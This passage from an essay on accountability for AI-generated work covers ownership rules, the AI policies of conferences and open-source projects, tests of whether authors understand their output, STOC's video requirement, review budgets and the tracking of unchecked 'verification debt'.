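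System ownership fails when the manager watches only an average error rate, which counts a misplaced label the same as an overcharge. It also fails if the manager needs someone else's permission to pause the agents. The company still needs an engineer who understands the billing code and can explain a particular bill to a customer, because an error rate can't show how that bill was calculated.

These rules can work together if the developer answers for understanding the change, the reviewer for having read what they said they read, and the manager for limiting the damage when both are wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar also consider letting the automated system deploy changes on its own authority, with the company liable for the results. They accept that this gives up on restoring individual responsibility.

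### Policies that organisations have adopted

Most published policies make whoever produces AI output responsible for it. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ban with a rule closer to the one used by the ACM, the professional body for computer scientists. Authors may generate content with AI if they disclose it appropriately and remain fully responsible for the work.

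Large open-source projects have similar rules. The Linux kernel's guidance forbids AI agents to add the sign-off line that certifies a contributor's right to submit code. A person must review all the AI-generated code, add the line themselves, and take full responsibility for the contribution. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, tells contributors to read AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it.

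Most projects seem to have no written AI policy. Research summarised by Rahman and colleagues examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

Companies publish fewer of their internal rules, but in October 2026 Amazon released a memo to its software engineers about a new description of their role. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that the company chose not to define good AI practice because any definition would look outdated within a year. Amazon would rather judge engineers by long-term results for customers, the business and their teams. By that standard, the developer in the billing example would be responsible for the overcharging no matter who wrote the code. But the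 memo concedes that such results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. A developer might have changed teams before anyone could judge the work.

Evidence that these policies work is thin. One study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews, and differed in code quality, but those projects may have been more careful to begin with. In the public projects covered by *3100 Opinions*, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Policies may have contributed, but so may better tools or the novelty wearing off. The company that He and colleagues studied moved in the opposite direction over the same months.

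### Testing whether people understand

A rule that the producer must understand the output is hard to enforce if nobody checks. The easiest way to check is to have the producer write down what the output is meant to do, ideally before the agent starts. The developer in the billing example could have written that a customer who upgrades on the 15th should pay $15. Anyone could then have compared that figure with the amount the code charges.

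Statements written afterwards are much weaker evidence of understanding, because AI can write those too. Amazon long relied on six-page memos in full sentences, on the theory that nobody could write one without thinking clearly. *On the Death of Amazon's Writing Culture* (Huynh, 2026) describes a recent meeting there in which a principal product manager presented such a memo. Within two minutes it was obvious that he was reading it for the first time. He was the most senior person in the room, and nobody spoke up. The anecdote is second-hand, but it shows why a company can't rely on junior colleagues being brave enough to ask questions.

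In a walkthrough, the author explains the output to a colleague and answers questions on the spot. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, tried to automate something similar for research papers. An AI model read each paper and wrote eight questions about it. In two, the person had to pick the accurate version of a specific claim. The other six covered the reasons behind a choice the paper didn't explain, background knowledge, and conditions under which the method or finding would fail. Each of the 31 researchers in the study had 15 minutes to answer questions on one of their own papers and another 15 for an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before.

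A randomly chosen score on someone's own paper would beat a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.90). Participants thought probing questions about minor details gave better evidence of understanding than questions about a paper's overall significance. For the billing change, asking what a customer who upgrades on the 15th pays might have exposed the bug, while asking why the change is needed would reveal little.

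A test with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. It might catch 70% of the people who don't understand their work while failing 10% of those who do. If ten out of 100 people don't understand their work, it would catch seven of them and wrongly fail nine others. Payan and colleagues therefore say that a poor result shouldn't by itself count as a violation. They also tested whether they could tell authors from strangers, which is easier than telling a careful author from one who let AI do most of the work and skimmed the result.

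Passing a test on the work shows that a person knows enough to check it, which Payan and colleagues call the "capacity to verify", but not that they did check it. An author could also study the paper just to pass. In a company that would be a good outcome, since someone would then understand the change.

Time is the main obstacle to testing people's understanding of every change. The average developer at the company that He and colleagues studied submitted about 44 pull requests in April 2026. Fifteen minutes of questions on each would take 11 hours a month per developer, not counting time spent on disputed answers. A company could find time for questions on high-risk changes and a few others chosen at random.

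### STOC's video requirement

The largest current trial of such a test is at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a worry that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and then give talks in which they can't answer basic questions. The 2027 conference requires authors to submit a 20- to 30-minute video with each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk personally, although AI may help with the slides and editing. Papers without a video by November 16, 2026 count as withdrawn.

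Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC also made submissions public, put authors' names on them and limited each author to five. Under its call for papers, all authors must be human and are fully responsible for what they submit.

Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that the STOC conference has asked for videos since 2020, originally because of Covid, and that she spends half a week on a good one. STOC now accepts a plain recording of a video call, which takes much less work. Even so, authors with five papers must record at least 100 minutes of talks, which gives them some reason not to submit work they can't explain.

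The new rules didn't keep submissions down to their old level. The public list shows 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought it reasonable to expect. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 people on the programme committee. That is feasible, but they also have to read the papers.

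STOC hasn't yet shown that the videos reveal which authors understand their work. Authors will learn the decisions on February 1, 2027, and the talks take place in June. Several rules changed at once and every paper needed a video, so even a better conference wouldn't show that the videos were responsible. Authors can also rehearse a script that AI wrote, and reviewers can't ask a recording follow-up questions. The organisers could learn more by having some reviewers watch the videos and predict which authors understand their papers. They could then compare those predictions with how the authors handle questions in June. Companies can ask such questions straight away, because they can usually reach the author in person or by phone.

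A group of theory faculty proposes that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and examine how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, mildly endorses this proposal, but warns that once committees judge people by their AI disclosures, people will word the disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly. A company could similarly base promotions on asking engineers to explain a few changes in depth instead of counting how many they merged.

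### A budget for review

Tests, walkthroughs and careful reading all use the same limited hours, which a company can budget. If ten engineers each set aside two hours a day, the team has 20 hours, enough for 25 reviews of 48 minutes. If its agents submit 40 changes a day, the other 15 have to wait, go out unread or not be made. The choice is no easier with a budget, but a manager makes it in the morning instead of leaving it to reviewers at the end of the day.

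Companies need to protect review hours from meetings and coding deadlines, and set a maximum caseload for each reviewer, here two or three changes a day. A review budget has to start from the hours reviewers have, because limiting each submitter isn't enough. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers for 2027 and newcomers to one, but STOC's organisers report that ICLR submissions still tripled to 60,000.

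Managers also need targets for review, not only for output. Otherwise time spent reviewing looks wasted, as it probably did at the company whose target counted only merged pull requests. One target can be coverage, the share of high-risk changes that someone other than the author has read. Another can be depth, which is harder to measure, but the share of planted faults that reviewers catch is a reasonable start.

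A coverage target alone would do harm, because the team above could raise its coverage from 25 changes to all 40 by cutting each review to 30 minutes or by clicking "Approve" without reading anything. In the memo, Terkowitz similarly calls metrics such as Amazon's counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed, and warns that they could lead to bad results if managers use them as targets, although they have so far correlated well with the outcomes Amazon cares about.

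### Keeping track of unchecked work

If that team releases the other 15 changes unread every day, it will have 300 unread changes after 20 working days. Reading them would take all of its review time for 12 days. The team therefore needs a record of which changes nobody has read, so that it can at least go back to the important ones.

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) offer a way to assign ownership and require understanding in scientific research. They define verification debt as the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a contribution. An unchecked idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt begins when someone uses the idea in a later claim or decision, and it grows as more work depends on the idea.

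The proposed remedy is a map of the project that connects its questions, claims, assumptions, sources, tests and outcomes. Each important item has a named reviewer and a record of whether, when and by whom it was checked. Before each consequential step there is a "decision gate", where an accountable person must clear the remaining debt or explicitly accept it. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, everything that depends on it goes back for review. In a company, the gates might come before a software release, a report to a client or the publication of quarterly accounts.

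Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest tracking how many items are unchecked, how old they are, how serious an error in them would be, and how much depends on them. A software team's list might look like this.

| Unread change | Age | Possible harm | Later changes that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart colours on an internal dashboard | 8 months | Almost none | 0 |
| Bills for mid-month upgrades | 3 weeks | Thousands of wrong bills | 6 |
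| Shared date function | 5 months | Wrong dates in billing and payroll | 40 |

The billing change and the date function deserve attention much sooner than the chart, even though the chart would come first by age alone. Perhaps nobody will ever need to read the chart's code. Age still matters for the date function, because the people who remember why it works as it does may have left.

Celik and Al-Hashimi say their proposed method still needs testing. It could add a lot of paperwork, a check may be recorded even if it was superficial, and a neat diagram can make a weak argument look sound. In the billing example, the records would have shown the debt as cleared after the silent approval, unless the reviewer had to state what they had read. Software teams would probably find the map easiest to maintain, because their tools already track many dependencies. For a consulting report, someone would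 have to trace by hand which recommendation rests on which unread source. An AI agent could draft the map, but a person would then have to check that too.

The paper also proposes using checking to train people. A doctoral student might write a first summary alone, compare it with an AI-assisted version, and then defend a key assumption to the supervisor. Junior engineers could likewise review a change before they see anyone else's comments, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague. Half an hour of this a day would take less of the senior engineer's time than one review. A company under pressure will be tempted to cut this practice first, and would then create its own missing junior loop.

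### Responsibility without capacity

Naming an owner doesn't give that person any more time. A senior engineer who can review 10 changes a day, but must now sign off on 20, still has time to review only 10. If the company changes nothing else, it has only chosen who will take the blame, creating what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Critics made this objection in 2026 about a senior sign-off rule that Amazon denies having introduced. PC Gamer wrote that the rule would arguably just add to the workload of a much smaller staff, because Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, similarly wrote that mandatory peer review needs the very people Amazon had been laying off. Because Amazon denies introducing the rule, the case illustrates the objection but can't confirm it.

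Responsibility can still make people check better when they have attention to spare, as payment and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third study, but no incentive can make up for a lack of time.

The objection applies most strongly to approver ownership, because reviewers rarely control how much work reaches them. A developer who chooses how many agents to run can fairly be held responsible for what the agents produce, but less so if a manager has told the developer to double the output. The best argument for system ownership is that it makes a manager responsible for the whole stream, and that manager can help review keep up by slowing the agents, adding reviewers or keeping billing changes small. The studies of company records didn't compare ownership rules, so they don't show whether system ownership works better in practice.

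It also depends on the manager having those powers in practice. A company could write the limits into the assignment, for example by stating that the billing manager answers for up to 25 changes a day and may refuse any beyond that. If sales or product managers can overrule that refusal, they should answer for the changes they push through.
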